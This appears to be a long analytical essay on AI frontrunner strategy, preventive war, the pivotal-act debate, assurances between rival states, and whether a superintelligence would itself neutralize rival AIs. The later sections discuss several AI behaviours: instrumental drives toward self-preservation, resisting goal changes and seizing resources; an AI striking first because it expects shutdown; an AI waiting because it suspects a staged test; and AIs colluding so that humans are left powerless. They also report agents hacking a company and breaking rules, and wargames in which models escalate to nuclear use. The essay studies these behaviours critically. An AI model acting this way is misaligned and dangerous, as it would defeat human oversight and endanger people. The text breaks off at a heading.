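David Luban (2004) asks what would happen if every state followed the same rule. He rejects a general permission for preventive war because it would lead to too many wars. He takes one reason for this from Thomas Schelling, and Shue (2005) develops it in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*. If preventive attacks are permissible, each rival must fear an attack by the other, which gives both a reason to attack. Under a firm rule against striking first, both are usually safer waiting.

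Luban makes an exception for rogue states, meaning militaristic states with an ideology favouring violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing ability to do serious harm. A frontrunner could perhaps argue that North Korea fits this description, but it would be harder to argue that China does, since it last fought a major war in 1979. Posner and Sykes (2004), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, also use an economic model to argue for widening the right of self-defence against rogue states under certain conditions.

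Luban excludes threats to a country's standard of living, so A couldn't attack just to stay richer than B. He also excludes threats whose gravity doesn't stem from the target's intentional actions. It is unclear whether this rules out the threat of uncontrolled AI, which B would build on purpose without intending the harm. If it does, Luban's exception doesn't cover A's best moral reason to attack.

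Shue thinks Schelling's objection doesn't apply to "predatory" terrorists, who will try to kill us whatever we do, because threatening them can't make them more hostile. The same would be true of an AI bent on eliminating humanity. But threats could make the government building it more hostile, and that government would decide whether to retaliate.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane focus more on who decides. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they would require a state planning a preventive attack to sign a contract with a diverse group of states and present its evidence to the Security Council. If the Council blocked the attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies. After an attack, an impartial body would check whether the state's claims were accurate and its actions proportionate. The state could face sanctions if they weren't, and so could states that had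 wrongly opposed the attack.

A frontrunner would struggle to meet these conditions during a brief lead. If B is China, taking the evidence to the Security Council would show it to B and warn B of the attack, because China sits on the Council. A could go to the democratic coalition instead, but if China were the frontrunner, that body would hardly be a neutral judge. Review afterwards is a bigger problem because, as Delaney argued about treaties, nobody could punish A. Before its lead became decisive, while it still needed other states' help, A would have to give them some real power over it, such as the ability to shut down its data centres.

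### The pivotal act debate

Some AI researchers have argued that a developer might have to stop everyone else even if it had no political rival. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this a "pivotal act". His argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022) has four main steps.

1. Chips and knowledge of algorithms keep spreading. Two years after the leader can build an AI able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to do so.
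2. If the leading developers hold back, they only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere.
3. Building a weak, safe AI doesn't help, because it can't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one.
4. So while only one or a few actors have AGI, they have to use it to do something drastic enough to prevent others from building an unaligned AGI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human survival.

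Eliezer Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act, one that would stop others from building dangerous AI, is "burn all GPUs", the chips that train AI systems. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be. He also thinks any AI able to do it would itself be dangerous, so he isn't confident that a developer could carry out a pivotal act safely.

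Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, had already replied to a version of the argument for disarmament that he had heard from dozens of people. Its premises are that AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts the premises, except that he would say "the world", rather than the first group, lets other projects continue. He denies that the conclusion follows, because the developer doesn't have to do everything itself. Before it has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate the technology.

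Critch also argues that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. A company planning to shut down its competitors has to hire people who will accept hostility towards the rest of the world, and they may come to distrust each other too. Employees who leave will tell competitors about the plan. The competitors will fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. If the company gets a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use the system before others can intervene. Critch wants humanity to have ways of destroying dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to build or control the means of doing so.

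In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch suggested that many states and companies could each build part of a system that detects rogue AI and disables the computers running it. Yudkowsky asked in a comment who would control this system and what violence they would use against countries that refused monitoring. He thought Critch's proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer.

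Critch and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether outsiders can be persuaded in time. One reader of Critch's first post objected that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another questioned a premise they share, suggesting that a safe AGI might protect people from unsafe ones without shutting them down, for example by developing vaccines quickly.

Yudkowsky is right that voluntary restraint by a few leaders wouldn't last. Scher and colleagues, who work at the institute he founded, estimate that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. But they conclude that governments should enforce a halt together. Critch's warning about intentions is also consistent with models in which rivals race or attack because they expect to be disarmed. The warning applies to governments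 as well as companies, since a government has no more authority over a foreign data centre than a company does.

### What a usurper loses

Legitimacy can restrain a frontrunner in two ways. The moral constraint is that A has no right to decide the future of people who never gave it that authority, even if nobody can resist. A also has a practical reason for restraint. Others who accept its authority provide help such as intelligence, money, chips, skilled staff and honest reports to inspectors, and A would lose much of this help if they came to see it as a usurper.

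Legitimacy can be valuable. The Security Council authorized the 1991 Gulf War, and other countries covered about $54 billion of its roughly $61 billion cost to the United States. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without clear authorization and paid for most of that war itself. Legitimacy doesn't explain all of this difference, because Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had urgent reasons of their own to pay in 1991.

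Superintelligence would make much of this help unnecessary. A reader of Critch's post described a trade-off between technical and political ability. In his view, somebody with unlimited technical ability could do without politics, but he didn't think anybody would reach that extreme.

Suppose 20 groups hide AI projects after A's attack, and A has an independent 95% chance of finding each one. A would then have only a 36% chance of finding them all. If people willing to help A reported half of the projects it would otherwise miss, that chance would rise to 60%. If A could find each project 99.9% of the time on its own, the same help would raise the chance only from 98% to 99%.

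So an overwhelming enough lead would make the asset nearly worthless, but a brief lead probably wouldn't be that overwhelming. A would still need foreign chip factories for a while, and local people to report hidden projects before they became dangerous. It could threaten them instead, but people who report out of fear have more reason to hide things. A could also lose their cooperation as soon as its intentions became known, well before it could do without them.

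The moral constraint doesn't weaken as A gets stronger. A leader who respects other countries' rights only to keep their cooperation would stop once that cooperation was no longer useful, which is when those countries would be least able to defend themselves.

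## Assurances and shared benefits in place of disarmament

A frontrunner might leave its rivals alone because a settlement would give it more than a war. In the main case of the two-country model, A has a 95% chance of winning now and expects to hold half the stakes once B catches up. If the stakes are worth 10 in total and each country would lose 1 by fighting, war is worth 8.5 to A and −0.5 to B. An agreement that gave A everything this year and five-sixths of the stakes in every later year would also be worth 8.5 to A, and 1.5 to B. With a slightly larger share for A, both would prefer the agreement to war.

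The agreement requires A to promise not to use its lead to take the rest, and B to promise to keep accepting a sixth after it has caught up and could insist on half. If A doesn't believe B, it expects only 5.5 from peace and still prefers to attack. If B doesn't believe A, it may try to sabotage A's project before the lead becomes decisive.

A brief lead makes A's promise easier to keep than B's, because A has to hold back only until B catches up. Patell and Guest note that rivals who expect an American advantage to be temporary don't need permanent assurances. Once B has caught up, it would be tempted to break its promise for as long as the agreement lasted, because moving from a sixth of the stakes to half would be worth about 3.3 to it. Patell and Guest study only promises by the United States and leave commitments by both sides to future research.

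### Why a dominant country is hard to believe

Patell and Guest argue that reassuring adversaries would protect the United States, since a frightened rival might attack. This is their answer to Americans who might object to giving any reassurance. They add that the United States at times designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

They think a decisive advantage would make A's promises less credible for two reasons. The power-shift problem is that A's good behaviour today, while other countries can still hurt it, is poor evidence of how it will behave when they can't. A penalty that looks enormous today might also be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. The type-shift problem is that A's intentions may change. A new president may be more aggressive than the last, or the same one may become more aggressive as domination starts to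 look achievable.

Suppose B would lose 1 from a preventive war and 5 from being trampled. In Patell and Guest's model, B then holds back only if it thinks the chance that A will turn aggressive is 20% or less (1 divided by 5). The model assumes that a preventive war always stops A, so a real government that doubted its attack would work should tolerate a higher chance. But B has to decide before A gets its lead, perhaps before anyone knows who A's next president will be.

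### Which costs would restrain an aggressive leader

Governments often make promises more believable by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest use four categories of cost from the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Kind of cost | When A pays it | Example | Would it restrain an aggressive A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if A breaks its promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would punish A for breaking | Yes, if the penalty exceeds the gain |
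| Sunk | Now, whatever A does later | Money spent on making AI systems follow rules | No |
| Installment | Later, whatever A does | The upkeep of a foreign military base | No |
| Reducible | Now, but A gets it back by keeping its promise | Assets that a third party holds | Yes, if A stands to lose enough |

Sunk costs fail as assurances because an aggressive leader gains more than a restrained one from being believed. Suppose B will start a war that leaves A worse off by 1 unless A makes some sacrifice to reassure it. A restrained A would sacrifice up to 1 to avoid the war, but an aggressive A that expected to gain 3 by exploiting its lead later would sacrifice up to 4. So any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive leader would deter the restrained one too. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

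A penalty for breaking the promise doesn't have this defect, but a damaged reputation is probably too small a penalty. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment that concluded such penalties can make assurances credible, though it concerned ordinary international politics in East Asia. A country with a decisive advantage would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant when it could have led by consent, but Patell and Guest doubt this loss would be enough to make it keep its promise.

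Patell and Guest find one situation in which a penalty would reveal A's intentions. An aggressive leader might fear B's recovery so much that it would rather fight early than accept a penalty large enough to stop it from using its advantage. A restrained leader would accept the penalty, so a refusal would show B that A is aggressive. A leader whose lead is about to end could plausibly be this afraid. B would learn A's intentions in time to act, but in the model it responds by going to war.

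### A bond worth three years of everything

A could deposit something valuable with a third party and agree to forfeit it if it attacks B. If A loses 1 by going to war, attacking is worth 8.5 to it and peace is worth 5.5, so the deposit has to be worth more than 3. Controlling everything the two countries are competing for is worth 1 a year, so the deposit would have to be worth more than three years of that control. With a deposit that large, an aggressive leader and a restrained one would both keep the peace, and B wouldn't need to work out which it was dealing with.

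B could post a smaller bond if it offered better terms. If A could count on two-thirds of the stakes in later years, peace would be worth 7, and a bond of just over 1.5 would be enough. But A might get the bond back by force. If it had a 50% chance of doing so, the bond would have to be worth more than 6. At 70%, it would have to be worth more than 10, the value of everything the two countries are competing for.

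Patell and Guest also see a problem with the return date, because A could wait to get its deposit back and then attack. That might not matter if A's lead is brief, as long as B has caught up by then. Their most practical suggestion is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked someone, and an American government planning an attack would have to deal with the host at the same time.

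This is clever, but the chips may not be worth enough. If A could replace them within a year, its loss would be at most about 1, a third of what the bond requires, unless a rival used that year to overtake it. The host would also need to be brave enough to punish a country that had just disarmed a great power. Patell and Guest speculate that A could deposit things AI won't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, but a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to recover them.

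### Making an attack impossible

A could instead try to make itself unable to trample B, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It could build AI systems that lack the necessary skills, or systems that refuse to use them no matter who gives the order. Systems without those skills would be hard to build because the skills may develop along with general ability. Current methods also can't make a system refuse reliably, and users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent.

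Even a system that refused to attack anyone might invent something that A's army could use without the system's help. To prevent this, A would have to keep its AI out of much useful science. The system might also help build a successor that doesn't refuse. A could require each system to build only successors with the same limits, but then nobody could easily correct a mistake in those limits, and a malicious leader could use the same method to make other rules permanent.

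Patell and Guest also consider active shields, which are weapons that work only after an enemy attacks. States already put electronic locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use, though these restrain individual officers and not the government. Active shields would have to make up most of A's arsenal and be hard to fool. A might fake an attack on itself to unlock them, and B might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A weapon whose restrictions depend only on its location would be harder to fool. For example, A could build a missile that disables itself in B's airspace. But that missile couldn't retaliate against B either, so A would still need other weapons to deter an attack.

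Under automatic degradation, a first strike by A would trigger damage to A's own assets, perhaps by cutting the power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this to the "snapback" clause of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which restored United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025. But the clause applied only to Iran, and no similar mechanism punished the United States for leaving the agreement in 2018. A frontrunner would therefore be accepting an automatic penalty of a kind that no great power accepted in the Iran agreement. It would also have to worry that B could trigger the penalty by faking an attack by A.

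### What each side would have to check

B would need to confirm that the AI systems it knows about can't or won't help A overpower it, and that A has no secret ones. Patell and Guest think both would be extremely difficult. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests, so a test today wouldn't show what the model will do next month. To rule out secret systems, B might have to track most of the computing power in A.

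One promising method builds limits into the chips, but its developers say it might still take several years. A country with a one-year lead would have to start the work long before it got that lead. Inspections could also shorten the lead, because B might learn how to build better AI by examining A's.

A could check on B more easily, at least at first, because it has the better AI. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and might even let countries make binding commitments. But B could openly break its promise once it had caught up, so B would also need to put up a bond or accept limits it couldn't quickly remove.

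More modest measures are available now. Patell and Guest suggest that American developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and that presidents appoint officials with records of restraint. Congress could also close gaps in its oversight. A president can limit notice of some covert operations to eight congressional leaders, and can delay that notice. A 2014 bill that never became law would have required consultation before significant armed conflicts, but it defined these as combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. An AI-run attack might not meet either condition.

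These measures could backfire. If a government suddenly announced strict rules for AI-designed weapons, its rivals might conclude that it was about to acquire them.

### When B isn't sure it is in danger

Most of the difficulties above are worst if B is certain that A will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Patell and Guest conclude that it would then be hard to make restraint credible without major policy changes and technical breakthroughs. They think credible restraint is much more feasible if B has realistic doubts about whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain one, and whether it would use it.

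In the earlier example, B would attack if it put its chance of being trampled above 20%. Suppose B sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that A gets it. B then sees only a 25% chance that A will be able to trample it, so it attacks only if it thinks A would be more than 80% likely to use the advantage. Appointments, public rules and years of talks might keep B's estimate below 80%, but they would be useless if the limit were 20% and B already assumed the worst.

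This is encouraging, but the assurances work best while A's advantage is still in doubt. During an intelligence explosion, B could become much more certain of that advantage within weeks. By then it would be too late to negotiate a bond or redesign an arsenal, and A would have less reason to agree to either.

### Whether abundance removes the motive

AI might make everyone so rich that they would have little left to fight over. The engineer Eric Drexler made this argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), a talk he later turned into an essay. Suppose A and B each have half of the world's resources. If the total grows by 50% and A takes 90% of the new total, B ends up much poorer than it started. If the total grows a thousandfold and A takes 90%, B ends up 200 times as rich as before.

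Drexler assumes for illustration that each doubling of wealth is worth about the same. If A and B each hold half the wealth and it grows a thousandfold, A gains about ten doublings by keeping its half, and taking B's half would add one more. He thinks the extra doubling isn't worth the risk of conflict, so each side does best by aiming for a division that the others find reasonably fair.

His argument depends on both growth and diminishing returns. In the two-country model, which has no diminishing returns, suppose AI doubles the stakes in every later year. If that growth happens only in peacetime, peace is worth 10 to A and war at most 9.5, so A never attacks. But if A would also get the growth after winning a war, war is worth about 18 before subtracting its cost. A then attacks if war costs less than about 8, which is twice the limit without growth.

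| Assumption about growth | Value of peace to A | Value of war before its cost | War pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 5.5 | 9.5 | 4 |
| Later stakes double, but only in peace | 10 | 9.5 | never pays |
| Later stakes double in peace or after victory | 10 | 18.05 | 8.05 |
| The same, but half is worth ten-elevenths as much as everything | 17.4 | 18.05 | 0.7 |

The last row adds the diminishing returns from Drexler's example, in which A's half gives it ten of the eleven possible doublings. A war that did A 1 unit of harm would no longer be worth fighting. If half were worth 95% as much as everything, A would keep the peace even if war did it no harm, because a 5% chance of defeat would outweigh the possible gain.

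Without diminishing returns, A would hold back only if war destroyed most of the growth. At a cost of 1, A still attacks if victory leaves it with more than about 18% of the growth it would have had in peace. A victor with superintelligence and intact factories could probably keep far more than that.

Diminishing returns are a reasonable assumption for food, medicine and houses, but a less plausible one for security, territory and supremacy. Rendall and colleagues accept that growth might ease tensions, but they also cite the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal, who argues that AI can't end scarcity. There is only one Taiwan, for example. A much richer B could also afford a much larger army, so abundance does little to reassure an A that fears B more than it envies B. Leaders who want their ideology to spread as widely as possible might value the second half of the world as much as the first.

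Drexler recognizes some of this. He wants to preserve relative status, with today's billionaires building starships while the world's poor have only orbital spacecraft, and he hopes defensive weapons will make wealth less threatening. He also admits that politicians don't yet take such growth seriously, so he proposes drafting agreements in unofficial talks for governments to use once events force them to reconsider. With a brief lead, A's government would have to use those drafts before most of the growth had happened, relying on a forecast.

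### Offers to share

Dario Amodei's 2024 proposal for a coalition of democracies combines a threat with an offer. According to *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, the coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the US programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

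The offer might attract many countries, but it doesn't reassure China, the rival a frontrunner would most want to reassure. The same plan would use AI to defeat censorship in autocracies and help democratize them. China's leaders would have to trust a militarily superior coalition that openly hoped to change how they governed. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark argues that the strategy is against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He reports that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

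Atoms for Peace is a mixed precedent. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency for peaceful use. The agency opened in 1957, and the United States helped dozens of countries build research reactors. But the common stock of uranium never became important, and neither superpower gave up its weapons in return for civilian help. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes.

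AI has even more uses than a reactor, so A would have to choose what to share. If A let B use its AI only through a remote connection, A could watch for misuse and cut B off, but B would then depend on A's goodwill, which is what B was worried about. If A handed over chips or a copy of the model, B could keep the benefits whatever A did later, but B would also catch up sooner. Finished products such as medicines avoid much of this problem, but they are worth less to a government that fears for its survival.

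Safety research is easier to share because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks on nuclear weapons. They think joint safety research might succeed where other cooperation fails, and that sharing results would signal a wish to avoid a race. The signal is weak, since an aggressive leader would also want its rival's AI to be safe, but the research is useful even if B learns nothing about A's intentions.

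A joint AI project would go much further and could deal with both promises at once, because neither country would have a separate lead to exploit. It would face some of the same obstacles as the Baruch Plan. A brief lead adds another obstacle, because A needs about five-sixths of the later stakes to prefer the project to a war. The partners could divide money in that proportion, but five-sixths of the votes would give A control of the project, and A might not join with only half. The best time to agree on equal votes is before either country knows which will be ahead.

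In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and coordinate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He wants the United States to watch Chinese progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society and data centres harder to damage, much as the Rideout strategy recommends. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium" and accepts that promises alone wouldn't produce it.

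Mazarr's strategy requires less of each side than a bond or a joint project, and it would help B survive a mistake about A's intentions. But it depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, and unevenly across fields, so that nobody ever gains a decisive advantage. Mazarr says the strategy would also absorb shocks if progress were more sudden. That seems doubtful for the trailing country, which would have only a pledge and whatever defences its rival's AI couldn't yet overcome.

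### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China have begun to talk about the dangers of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a disappointing 2024 meeting in Switzerland, where the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and raised American export controls instead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. In November 2024, the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

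The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep models like Mythos away from non-state actors.

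At a second summit, in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman calls them an artificial intelligence dialogue and says the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

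The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. The channel could prevent an accidental war. If an American agent got into Chinese military networks by accident, China's leaders might think a disarming attack had begun, and an early warning could persuade them to wait. But a frontrunner that really was attacking could send the same warning to gain a few hours.

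On 10 November Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), from HeadTopics, adds that he expected Trump and Xi to take the dialogue further at a regional summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The plans he described included no inspections and no limits on how either country could use a lead.

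Patell and Guest would class most of this as cheap talk, but they think regular diplomacy lets governments negotiate stronger commitments and stay informed about each other's intentions. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA also quotes, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both governments share this view, China has little reason to accept a permanently smaller share, and the United States has little reason to give up its lead in exchange for a promise.

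## Whether a superintelligent AI would itself neutralize rival AIs

An AI could advise A's leaders on whether to launch a disarming attack on a rival, carry out an attack they had ordered, or attack for its own purposes without permission. In the first two cases, people still make the decision, and the AI can only make an attack more or less likely. An AI acting for itself would not answer to voters or generals, and its rivals would be other AIs, including some that nobody had built yet.

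### Why almost any goal could favour removing rivals

The main argument that an AI would attack for its own purposes is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Stephen Omohundro set out an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence*. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paper clips will both do better if they keep running, stop anyone from changing their goals, and get more computing power, energy and materials, even if neither has survival or power as a final goal.

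For either of them, another superintelligence would be the most dangerous obstacle. People might not notice what the AI was doing, or might be unable to stop it, but an equally capable AI with different goals could outwit it, shut it down or take its resources. The best time to prevent this would be before the rival had finished training, when it could neither defend itself nor offer anything in return for being left alone. So the first superintelligence, like country A, would have only a limited time to act.

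A superintelligent AI could neutralize its rivals without being hostile to anyone. Rendall and colleagues think the main danger is an AI whose plans harm others as a by-product. They also describe a security dilemma between people and an AI that isn't yet superintelligent. People fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI expects people to shut it down, so both may have a reason to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate. Two rival AIs could easily end up in the same position.

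Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are confident that a superintelligence would do something like this. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that current training methods would give it strange goals that nobody chose, and that hardly any of these would be best served by leaving humanity alive. One reason they give is that people who had built one superintelligence could build another.

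Most researchers are less sure. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Instrumental convergence applies to a system that makes long-term plans to bring about some result in the world, and nobody knows how well a superintelligence would fit that description.

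### Whether an AI would share human reasons for restraint

Bostrom also thought that a human group might leave a decisive strategic advantage unused because limited wants, caution, confusion about the results and trouble coordinating often hold people back. He thought an AI might have none of these limitations.

People usually value each additional unit of wealth less than the last, so a government won't normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much. But an AI might value ten times the resources ten times as much. Suppose an AI has a 97% chance of surviving if it leaves its rival alone and a 95% chance if it attacks, with a failed attack destroying it. If it needs only a small, fixed amount of resources, it leaves the rival alone. If it wants as much as possible and peace would leave it with half, it attacks, because a 95% chance of everything is worth almost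 twice as much as a 97% chance of half.

But the AI with limited wants would also attack if its chance of success rose above 97%, because attacking would then be less risky than coexisting with its rival.

The effect of caution is harder to judge. Some people avoid gambles that would pay off on average, settle for what is good enough, or refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit. Bostrom thought an artificial agent need not be like this. He wrote before modern language models, which may be more like people in this respect than he expected because they learn from human writing and developers train them to follow rules. But caution could also lead an AI to act against its rivals, since an AI that hated risk might think that living beside an unfamiliar AI of equal power was the bigger gamble. Rendall and colleagues add that AIs that don't make gaining power a priority are likely to lose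 influence to those that do.

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be less confused than people about what would follow an attack. But it might still not know whether a secret laboratory had an equally capable system, and attacking known rivals would warn any hidden one. A threatened rival could also create new opponents. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that such an AI could send its source code and instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. An AI that saw an easy chance to attack might also suspect that its developers had staged it as a test, which would be a reason to wait until it could check.

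Human conspirators find it hard to coordinate because they have to fear each other. In Bostrom's example, 60 members of a group of 100 could seize power from the rest, but then 35 of the 60 could turn on the other 25. Each member therefore has a reason to keep to the existing rules. A unified AI would not face this risk, but a superintelligence might run as millions of copies with different instructions.

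AI agents have already broken rules in pursuit of a reward. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That August METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. Rendall and colleagues cite it as evidence that AIs knowingly violate rules designed to constrain them.

The incident says little about whether AIs that had defeated every rival would stay united, since they would then have far more to divide.

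A final reason for restraint is that the AI might still depend on people to run power stations and make chips. If it attacked a rival openly, those people might stop helping it or try to shut it down. But it might be able to get people to stop the rival instead. A's government already has reasons to stop B, so the AI might only have to encourage that government to get rid of B's system.

### Whether rival AIs could settle instead

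A war between two AIs would destroy data centres and chips that either could have used, so both should prefer a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's theory of war to a conflict between humanity and AIs of roughly human-level power. He expects bargaining to fail more often than it does between countries. The two sides could easily disagree about who would win, because nobody can turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory and no such war has happened before. The AIs' power might also jump suddenly, which would create a severe commitment problem. People and AIs would also lack the shared landmarks, such as coastlines and the distinction between soldiers and civilians, that help countries keep their wars limited.

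Some of these problems look less serious when both sides are AIs. Both would have data centres to lose, so they could more easily agree on what not to attack. They might also judge each other's strength better than people could. Sudden jumps in power would remain a problem, and might get worse, since both sides could improve themselves. Goldstein points out that some bargains themselves shift power. If one side lets the other improve itself a little, it will face a stronger opponent the next time they bargain.

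Suppose AI X has a 95% chance of defeating its rival Y. The winner would take all the resources, but fighting would destroy 10% of them. War is then worth 85.5% of the total to X and 4.5% to Y, so both would prefer a deal that gave X 95% and Y 5%. But Y might be planning to cheat. If a failed deal would leave X with nothing, X prefers war once it thinks the chance of failure is above 10%, the same as the share of resources that war would destroy. If X were so far ahead that fighting would destroy only 0.1%, it would prefer war once it thought the chance of failure was above 0.1%.

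A deal is therefore hardest to reach when one AI is far ahead. Goldstein excludes AIs far stronger than humans from his analysis for a similar reason. The stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power grows. People don't bargain with anthills, and a superintelligence whose nearest rivals were months behind might likewise see little reason to bargain with them.

X and Y could try to make their promises easier to check. *Freeing Thucydides*, a forum post that describes itself as speculative, suggests that AIs could inspect each other's weights, hold them in joint custody or jointly train a successor. If the successor served both AIs and controlled all their weapons, they would in effect have merged, because neither would have separate forces to break the deal with. Even AIs with completely opposed goals could hold a lottery weighted by their strength and accept the result instead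 of fighting. This wouldn't apply to AIs that valued each other's losses for their own sake, because they wouldn't see destruction as a waste.

The post acknowledges that reading a model's weights doesn't reveal how it will behave, and that one side could subtly sabotage a joint successor, but argues that verification only has to be good enough to make the deal better than the alternative. This is right, but the example above shows that this standard could be demanding for an AI with a large lead.

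Yudkowsky also expects advanced AIs to be able to coordinate. He argued in *AGI Ruin* that they could do so by reasoning about each other's code, and warned that people couldn't take part in these agreements. A's AI and B's AI might avoid a war with each other and leave both countries powerless.

A commenter on *Freeing Thucydides* asked whether AI would improve coordination faster than it raised the risk of somebody taking everything. This matters a great deal if the lead is brief, because the leading AI and its rival would need reliable ways to check each other before the leading AI could safely win without such checks. A rival still in training couldn't negotiate. Its developers could negotiate for it, but the leading AI would then have to rely on human promises.

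### How current models behave in wargames

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran wargames in which five language models, all now long out of date, controlled invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two players led rival nuclear superpowers. On every turn, each announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, once because a model chose it and twice because simulated accidents made a player's action more extreme than the one it had chosen. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions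 or surrendering, even when losing badly.

The results for games with a deadline are the most relevant to a brief lead. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and rarely used nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it won six of eight and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game. Payne suspects that its safety training created a high threshold for escalation rather than a firm prohibition. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of the rest of the scenario.

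In every game about a rising and a declining power, models also argued for acting before the balance shifted. The scenario had told players that the opportunity might not come again, so this is weaker support for the logic of preventive attack than it would be if the models had come up with the argument themselves.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. Eight models chose between fixed options in 151 scenarios, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. The questions closest to disarming a rival were about how strongly a country should intervene against another country's nuclear programme when its own survival was threatened. Even then, DeepSeek-V3.2, which chose strong intervention most often, did so in only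 9% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in fewer than 1%.

The difference between the two studies probably comes partly from their design. A model answering a single question has nothing to win, while Payne's players were competing for territory against an opponent that might keep escalating. An AI trying to stay ahead of a rival would be more like Payne's players.

These simulations can't show what a superintelligence would do. The models were advising or playing human leaders rather than pursuing their own goals, and they had learned from a large body of Cold War writing about how leaders think. They had nothing real to lose and could probably tell that they were in an exercise. They also couldn't inspect each other's weights or train a joint successor, so the games can't test the most promising ways for AIs to reach a settlement. At most, the games show that a model's restraint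 in one setting is weak evidence of its restraint in another.

### How models treat other models

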